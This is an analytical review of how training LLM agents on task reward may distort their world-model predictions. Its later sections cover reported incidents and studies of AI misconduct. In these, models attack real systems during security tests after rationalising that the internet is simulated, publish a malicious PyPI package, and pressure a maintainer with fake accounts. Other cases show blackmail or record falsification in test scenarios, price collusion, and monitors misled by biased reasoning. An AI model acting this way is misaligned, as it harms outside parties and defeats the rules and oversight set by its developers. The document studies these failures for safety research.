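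Writing the world model as code makes it easy to guarantee that predictions don't depend on the agent's goal. A function that receives only the state and the action returns the same prediction for any goal, much like the textbook belief update. Later reinforcement learning cannot change the function unless someone lets the agent rewrite it. Developers can read the function, test it against recorded outcomes and fix a mistake for all future uses. They should still check how the model wrote it, since a model that knew the goal could have built in a convenient assumption.

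The approach works best where someone can write down the rules. According to the survey, models have translated the rules of games into programs that support planning, and the resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested. Everyday knowledge and the behaviour of unfamiliar websites are much harder to put into code, and each new environment may need its own program. For example, a hotel's refund policy would be easy to encode, but only if the agent had the text.

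An agent that uses a program to predict the effects of its actions still needs to know the current state of the world. For example, an agent that manages files could have a function that correctly predicts that deleting a file in use will crash the program using it. But if the agent can't check whether the file is in use, it has to estimate the chance. If that estimate comes from the language model, training on reward could distort it before the code runs.

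The goal can also affect what the agent observes. TESS stops exploring once it has seen every object the goal requires, which saves time but can leave other objects out of its description of the home. Its code cannot predict damage to objects missing from that description. To enforce a rule against breaking things, a developer would have to make the agent look for whatever the rule protects, even when the task doesn't require it.

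## Training prediction and action together or in stages

Developers can also train an agent to predict the results of its actions, hoping it will then choose better actions without simulating their outcomes first. The main methods use the same network weights for predicting and acting. These methods differ in when the network learns to predict and in how training scores its predictions.

### Predicting first, then learning from reward

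Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from recorded demonstrations by experts. At each step of a demonstration, the agent's initial model proposes several other actions, and the environment shows what each one leads to. The model trains on these results with the prediction loss

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

Here, s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the text of the next state. The loss is small when the network gives the real next state a high probability, whether or not that state is good for the task. The agent then learns to imitate the expert's actions, and in three environments it then trains on task reward with GRPO.

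In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 47.3% with imitation alone to 58.6% when it learned to predict before imitating. Across the other seven benchmarks and three models, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 8.9 points. Agents that had learned to predict were still ahead after GRPO, although the gap sometimes narrowed. These comparisons measure task success, so they don't show whether the agents could still predict as well at the end of training.

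*Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SPA, which follows a similar order. The agents play puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Before moving, the agent writes down the current board and the board it expects next. The researchers replace both with the true boards, fine-tune the model on the corrected text and then train it on task reward.

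For Qwen2.5 1.5B, SPA raised success at Sokoban to 59.8%, from 25.6% with task reward alone. Most of that gain came from adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the prompt, which reached 52.7% without any prediction stage. On FrozenLake, another grid game, the prediction stage contributed far more, raising success from 27.6% to 70.9%. At Sokoban, the stage helped only when the predictions were correct. When the model trained on its own uncorrected boards, success was 39.2%, lower than without the stage.

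SPA's forecasts are part of the agent's reasoning. If the agent keeps writing them in the second stage, task reward can reinforce a forecast along with the move that follows, as it reinforced the "2%" in the file example. This is fairly harmless in Sokoban, where a false forecast tends to lead to a bad move, but it would be more harmful in a task where a false forecast leads to higher reward.

### When reinforcement learning rewards accuracy

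*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, which also teaches prediction first but uses GRPO. The model reasons about an action, then predicts the next state in text. An embedding model converts the predicted and real next states into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

RWML's first stage uses reinforcement learning without task reward. Suppose the file agent predicts that deleting a file will crash a service. It gets a reward of 1 if the service crashes, even though the crash is bad for the user, and it would get 0 for wrongly predicting that the service would keep running. Two agents with opposite goals would get the same reward for the same prediction. *RLVR-World* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate prediction, but its world models are separate from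 the agent. Task reward doesn't shape beliefs in either method's prediction training, but RWML then trains the same network on task reward, which could shape them.

An all-or-nothing accuracy reward also favours predicting the most likely outcome every time. If a deletion crashes a service 30% of the time, a model that always predicts "no crash" earns 0.7 on average, while one that predicts a crash 30% of the time earns 0.58. A developer who sampled forecasts from the trained model to estimate the risk might therefore see no crashes. This error doesn't depend on the agent's goal, but a rule with a 5% limit on crash risk would still fail to block the deletion. The prediction loss above avoids the error because its average is lowest when the network assigns a crash a probability of exactly 30%.

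RWML made predictions much more accurate. On unseen steps in the household game ALFWorld, the share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, it rose from 18.9% to 73.8%. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, accepted only those with every detail that mattered for the task. After training, they accepted 67% on ALFWorld and 61% on τ²-Bench. Success at ALFWorld tasks also rose, from 13.0% to 32.6%, before the model had received any task reward. A control that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 15.1%.

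How prediction accuracy was scored during training made a large difference. When a language model judged the predictions and gave partial credit, ALFWorld success fell to 3.6%, and the judge sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the game. Supervised training on the same transitions left success at 2.8%, and after task training that model did no better than one that had skipped the prediction stage.

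In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Internalizing the Future*, by contrast, task success does enter the reward for a forecast. Before acting, the agent describes what it expects and states a probability q that it will succeed. Part of the reward for this text is

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The squared term rewards honest confidence, but the first I is task reward. Suppose a file agent succeeds whenever it deletes. If it writes that a file is idle, states 100% and deletes, it earns 1. If it writes that the file is in use, states 0% and leaves it alone, it earns 0. Both stated chances of success are perfectly accurate, yet training favours the description that leads to the deletion. A second reward, for predicting events that then occur, would correct this only if the agent later found out that the file had been in use.

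### Training both at once

An agent's log already records what followed each action, and ordinary GRPO leaves that text out of the loss. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put it back for agents that work in a command-line terminal:

total loss = GRPO loss on the agent's tokens + λ × cross-entropy on the terminal's output

Cross-entropy is the earlier prediction loss averaged over tokens, and λ sets its weight. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 12 of 445 attempts after GRPO and in 23 after ECHO.

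The two losses can help each other or compete, depending on λ, the weight on the prediction loss. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well. Below that range, the policy loss dominated and prediction sometimes got worse. At 0.1, the agent's performance stalled or declined, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless actions whose output was easy to predict. The prediction loss doesn't directly reward actions for having predictable results, so the damage probably came through the shared weights. The collapse also shows a danger of letting the policy choose the predictor's data, since an agent that does very little is easy to predict.

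Training on prediction alone can also change behaviour. Shrivastava and colleagues took a trained ECHO agent, switched off task reward and trained it for up to 100 more steps only to predict the terminal's output. On a set of Python tasks, success rose by as much as 10 points from about 11%, after they had filtered out attempts with invalid commands. On another set, it fell by 3.9 points. None of this training targeted the agent's own tokens, so the change must have come through weights that prediction and action share.

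Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use a similar combined loss in a method called PaW. They train prediction only on the 75% of steps at which the agent was least sure what to do. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss of 1 − p for each token, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that appeared, and ignore tokens for which p was already above 0.2. Finally, they set the weight of the prediction loss separately for each group of attempts at a task:

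λ = 1 − average reward / maximum reward

With Qwen2.5 1.5B, PaW raised ALFWorld success from 70.0% under GRPO to 77.9%. Shuffling the records, so that actions no longer matched their results, cut success to 72.2%, which suggests the agent was learning what its actions do. With ordinary cross-entropy, success fell to 68.5%, below GRPO alone. Cross-entropy may have helped in ECHO because its weight there was only 0.05, whereas PaW's weight can be as high as 1.

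PaW's formula for λ makes sense for improving performance, because an agent that often fails has more to learn about its environment. But it would work badly for the file agent. The weight on the prediction loss would fall from 0.625 when three of eight attempts end in a rewarded deletion to 0.125 when seven do. Training for accurate prediction would therefore weaken as the agent learned to delete more files, even if it deleted them because it underestimated the risk.

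The 0.2 cutoff also makes the network's probabilities harder to use. Suppose a deletion crashes a service 1% of the time, and the network already expects this. The 99% of deletions that don't cause a crash produce no update, because the network gave that outcome a probability above 20%. Each crash raises the predicted probability of a crash until it exceeds 20%, and nothing in this loss lowers it before then. The network can therefore learn which outcomes are possible, but not how often the rare ones happen.

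The SPA paper offers some evidence against mixing the objectives. VAGEN, an earlier method, rewards accurate descriptions and predictions during reinforcement learning. With the same model, it reached 44.5% at Sokoban, while SPA reached 59.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two rewards interfered with each other. But SPA also teaches prediction with corrected text instead of a reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order.

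### Whether task reward erodes the predictions

Both co-training papers measured how training on task reward alone affected prediction, and their results differ. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their agents on 2,168 logs from a larger model, so that no agent was predicting the results of its own actions. GRPO, which used only task reward, barely changed the cross-entropy on these logs. ECHO lowered it for Qwen3-8B from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on a less familiar set.

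Lu and colleagues found some erosion of prediction in Qwen2.5 1.5B after GRPO. They asked the model to pick the real next observation from eight options in 256 unseen ALFWorld cases. It was right 28% of the time before training, 22% after GRPO and 42% after PaW. The drop from 28% to 22% is only about 15 cases and could be chance. However, perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which 1 is perfect, showed the same pattern. It was 1.81 before training, 1.98 after GRPO and 1.38 after PaW. The models and environments differ too much to say why one study found erosion and the other did not. In both studies, agents trained with an added prediction loss predicted better than they had before training.

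The most useful figure for the staged methods, prediction accuracy after task training, is missing. RWML's accuracy scores only compare the model before and after the prediction stage. There is indirect evidence that task training altered the model only slightly, because it changed about as many weights after RWML as it did when starting from the original model. But a small change in weights can still change a particular estimate a lot.

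Average scores could also hide the change that matters for rules. Suppose one token in every thousand reveals whether a file is in use, the true chance is 30%, and training on task reward moves the network's estimate from 30% to 2%. The average cross-entropy would rise by about 0.0006, too little to notice beside a starting value of 0.29. A tester would have to score those tokens separately to detect the change.

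These scores also don't cover claims such as "2%" that the agent writes in its own turn, where the prediction loss doesn't apply. Developers could instead have the agent run a command that checks the file, and read the probability the network gives to "in use" before the reply arrives. Task reward is never applied to that reply, but training on the reward could still shift the probability through the shared weights.

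### Predicting only what matters for the decision

Much of what an agent observes is irrelevant to its task, so learning to predict all of it can waste training. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DGS-WM, a method for selecting what to predict. It divides each observation into pieces, such as sentences or parts of a web page. It then shows the network one piece at a time and measures the probability the network assigns to the agent's actual next response. The network learns to predict only the pieces that score more than half a standard deviation above the average, with less weight on those it already predicts confidently.

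Ran and colleagues tested this on questions that require several searches. Qwen3-1.7B answered 18.9% correctly with GRPO, 17.7% with ECHO and 22.1% with DGS-WM. DGS-WM also did better than task reward alone in all 12 further comparisons across models and algorithms, though sometimes by less than a point. ECHO did worse than task reward alone in five of them, all with a 1.5-billion-weight model. Small models may lack the capacity to predict everything and still act well, as Shrivastava and colleagues also suggest.

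The selection makes the world model depend on the task objective again, because the agent's next response determines what counts as relevant, and task reward trains that response. Suppose a tool returns three lines about a file, and the agent then deletes it. Each line is scored by how probable it makes the deletion: "Size: 2 GB" scores −0.8, "Folder: temporary" scores −1.0, and "Open in: backup program" scores −1.8. Only the size line is above the cutoff of about −0.98, so the network learns to predict only the size. It gets no practice at predicting that the file is open in a backup program, which should have stopped the deletion.

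This method resembles value equivalence, in which a world model keeps only the facts that affect reward, but it could also distort probabilities. Suppose a warning appears in 30 of 100 checks and the agent heeds it in 10. If the method keeps the warning as a training target only when the agent heeds it, the network will learn to predict a warning about 10% of the time instead of 30%. That figure would fall further if the agent learned to ignore more warnings.

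Every target is still real text, so the method never directly rewards a false prediction. The agent also sees the full observation when it acts. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a piece can fit the agent's response without having caused it. A developer could reduce the problem by always including among the targets whatever the agent's rules mention, such as open files.

### What sharing gains and what it costs

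Engineers have a strong case for using one network. This table compares success with task reward alone and with prediction training added. The rows use different tests, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Model and test | Task reward alone | With prediction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWML | Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| ECHO | Qwen3-14B, TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.2% | 10.8% |
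| PaW | Llama 3.2 3B, WebShop | 4.0% | 62.2% |
| PaW | Qwen2.5 14B, WebShop | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| DGS-WM | Qwen3-8B, multi-search questions | 35.8% | 40.5% |

Prediction training helps most when task reward provides little training signal. Llama 3.2 3B almost never succeeded at WebShop under GRPO, so it learned almost nothing from reward. Its failed attempts still showed how the website responds to clicks, and once the model had learned from those responses, it began to succeed and earn reward. Prediction training can also replace some human effort. Early Experience agents trained with an eighth of the demonstrations did better at WebShop than agents that imitated all of them.

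Co-training also adds little overhead. PaW increased training time and memory by about 2% and added no overhead when running the agent, whereas a separate simulator is a second model to train and run. A shared predictor also keeps learning about the situations the agent encounters as its behavior changes, while a frozen one goes out of date.

Better prediction may also make agents safer. On τ²-Bench, RWML cut the share of invalid tool calls from 24.9% to 8.8%. An agent that can't predict what its commands will do will break rules by accident, however fully its world model and policy are separated.

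But the figures in the table compare each agent with one that had no prediction training, not with one that consults an equally good separate predictor. They therefore show the value of learning to predict, but not necessarily of sharing weights. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* does cite earlier findings that learning prediction and action in one model can work better than training a separate world model.

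Developers lose an independent check on the agent's predictions when the predictor and policy share a network. They can test a separate predictor against records, freeze it and ask it the same questions however often they retrain the policy. In a shared network, every policy update also changes the predictor, so earlier test results may not hold for the current version. If the agent's risk estimates then fall, developers can't tell from its forecasts alone whether it has learned something about the risks or shifted its estimates towards whatever earns reward. The problem is worst for rare harms, where records are scarce and developers would most want an independent check.

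Staged training can recover some of this with little extra effort. Developers can save a copy of the network after the prediction stage, before it receives any task reward, and use it to check the risks of the final agent's actions. The copy would have learned from real results, so it should predict the environment better than the base model. It would lack anything the agent learned later, and running it would take as much compute as running a second model, at least for the decisions it checks.

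Co-training has no prediction-only stage, because task reward acts on the weights from the first update. Developers could instead train a separate adapter for the original model on the agent's logs, using only the prediction loss. That predictor would have its own weights and training signal, but the agent's choices would still determine which outcomes appeared in its training data.

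## Evidence from released models and real incidents

Companies train their released models on far more tasks than any of these experiments used, but they rarely publish comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning. They mostly publish test scores. Since the summer of 2026, they have also published investigations of incidents in which a model acted on a false belief about its surroundings.

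### Calibration and hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points in the pretrained model and 7.4 points after post-training, the further training a model gets once it has learned to predict text. Post-training combines several methods, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reward.

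A model can lose this kind of calibration without losing any knowledge. Rewarding only correct answers, like all-or-nothing rewards for predictions, pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, even if that answer is right only 60% of the time. The probability then describes only what the model will choose and is no longer a forecast of whether the answer is right.

Later reports more often give rates of hallucination, meaning confident false answers. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more of them correctly, 59% against 47%, because it made more claims overall. That year, OpenAI also compared two small models on SimpleQA. o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined to answer 1%. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, the figures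 were 22%, 26% and 52%. The two models seem to have known about the same amount, so the difference in errors came mostly from how willing they were to guess. These models are now several generations old, but any hallucination rate that doesn't count refusals separately still mixes what a model knows with how willing it is to guess.

### Treating the real internet as a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes false beliefs that affected whether a rule applied, which wrong answers to trivia questions rarely do. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

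In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. While trying to register, it noticed a check that looked like part of the real internet. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on. Mythos 5 still accepted the rule against attacking real systems but judged that it did not apply, much as the file agent does when it writes "2%". When 15 outside systems installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as part of the exercise.

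Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the log in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model clearly did so in its reasoning for only 1%. This comparison overstates the bias, because the prompt gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, and the copies had not seen it. The copies also had to say whether each output looked real, while the original model could ignore that question and did so for 27% of the outputs.

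Trusting the prompt was reasonable at first. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated. One observation four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would reduce the odds to about 25 to 1, and four independent ones would make it 72% likely that the internet was real. Mythos 5 saw many such signs over almost 1,900 actions and explained them as features of an elaborate simulation. If a model can explain every sign this way, it will never discover its mistake.

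The investigators also paused the log at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later almost to zero, then rose to about 40% after the system condensed the earlier part of the log. This suggests the belief depended partly on the model's own earlier writing, as in the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

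In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% and did not stop. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

### Whether the belief controlled the actions

To find out, Anthropic replayed parts of the log with altered evidence. When it added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload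 it in 22% of replays.

The model therefore acted as if the rule protected only systems it was certain were real. Correcting the model's estimate would not have been enough here, because a conditional rule can fail even when the estimate is accurate if the model requires more certainty before following the rule.

Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also affected how the model read new evidence.

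A tool that turns internal activity into written descriptions gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool described them as real. But the tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic considers this result inconclusive.

The belief mattered more for a second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research. It spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped if the investigators began its reasoning by stating that the situation was real, and never stopped if they began it by stating that the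 internet was simulated.

Pressure to finish the task seems to have contributed to this model's error. In replays where the instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. When it didn't have that option and saw unmistakable evidence that the systems it had found were real, it left them alone but always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

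The other two models did not claim to be in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It accessed the company's site in about 69% of replays, and adding evidence that the company was real only lowered this to 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, mostly to read pages, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It then attacked outside systems that it thought were part of the exercise. Different false beliefs therefore had the same effect, and a safeguard that checked only whether a model thought its surroundings were real would have missed half of these incidents.

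### What training may have contributed

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. According to the September assessment, the company had described them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no single cause in training.

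Classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. The most common form was reasoning that an instruction could be broken because the tests wouldn't check whether it was followed. Episodes that excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the setting was simulated were much rarer, at about 0.025%. Because these rates did not rise, Anthropic concludes that training did not consistently encourage the behaviour.

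The rates are only moderate evidence for that conclusion, because biased reasoning can mislead a classifier too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when given the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it. Howe and Carroll saw a similar effect in their small monitor.

In the training tasks where models used the simulation excuse, the websites really were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that training in so many artificial settings may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. A predictor trained only for accuracy on the same episodes would learn that assumption too, so training it without task reward would not solve the problem. Its training data would also have to include real settings.

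One comparison does show that the choice of rewarded tasks affects biased reasoning. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained a copy of it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the saved version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

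The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same test. In a simulated repeat of the security exercise, they took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that the setting was fake. This time they were right, so the result is a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

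### Other judgements that a situation is not real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access, so the access was not a configuration error. The institute's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

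Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the clearest case. As in the PyPI replays, the model's actions did not reliably follow from its answer to a direct question.

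Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Gemini interpreted artificial scenarios, such as ones where it could falsify patient records before an audit or blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. They used a language model to classify Gemini's interpretation of each scenario from its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning treated the scenario as a possible trap or safety test, but more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or harmless simulation. In one blackmail case, Gemini described the executive's affair as part of a "classic puzzle setup".

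The study shows an association between Gemini's interpretation and its behaviour, but the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour. Gemini might have chosen an action first and then found an interpretation to excuse it. In an online discussion of the results, one researcher reported that telling Gemini it was in an alignment test eliminated the unethical behaviour in these scenarios. This is better evidence of a causal effect, although being told this also lets the model infer what the testers want. A critic in the same discussion suspected motivated reasoning, and predicted that models would mistake more safety tests for puzzles as they were trained on tasks that reward ability. Developers could check this prediction by comparing versions of a model saved during training.

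*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* offers another explanation. It argues that a language model has no separate goal, but works out what kind of scenario it is in and writes whatever fits. An action would then be a kind of prediction, and there would be no policy to separate from the world model. This could explain why Gemini sometimes recognised a safety test and behaved badly anyway. The explanation fits the PyPI replays less well, since Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it wrote that the internet might be real.

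A model can also find a way around a rule that it has accepted as applying in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ran a simulated vending business. It first ruled out fixing prices with competitors as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, when a price war was hurting its business, it wrote that it was uncertain whether explicit coordination would break competition rules, and then colluded.

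### Missing comparisons

None of these investigations tested the same model before it received any task reward. Anthropic compared early, middle and late stages of reinforcement learning, so any bias from human writing or supervised training would already have been present at the first stage. The incidents also involved different models with different mixes of training tasks, and Anthropic has not published those mixes in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the training.

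The cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic searched about 481 million logs for signs of internet access and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs. This search could show that similar break-ins were rare, but not how often models explain away evidence in ordinary work, where the result might be a deleted file that nobody investigates.

Outside scrutiny has been limited so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, assesses the company's wider claims about risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. In its September assessment, Anthropic announced a separate agreement under which METR is to investigate the four incidents with much broader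 access to logs and staff.

Anthropic could supply part of the missing comparison from its own records. It could show the same passages from the logs, including the original prompt, to versions of Mythos 5 from before, during and after reinforcement learning, and ask each version for the probability that the systems were real. Half the passages should come from genuine simulations. If the later versions gave lower probabilities for both halves, they would have become quicker to assume a simulation. If they also became worse at telling the halves apart, they would have lost some of their ability to recognise the real internet.
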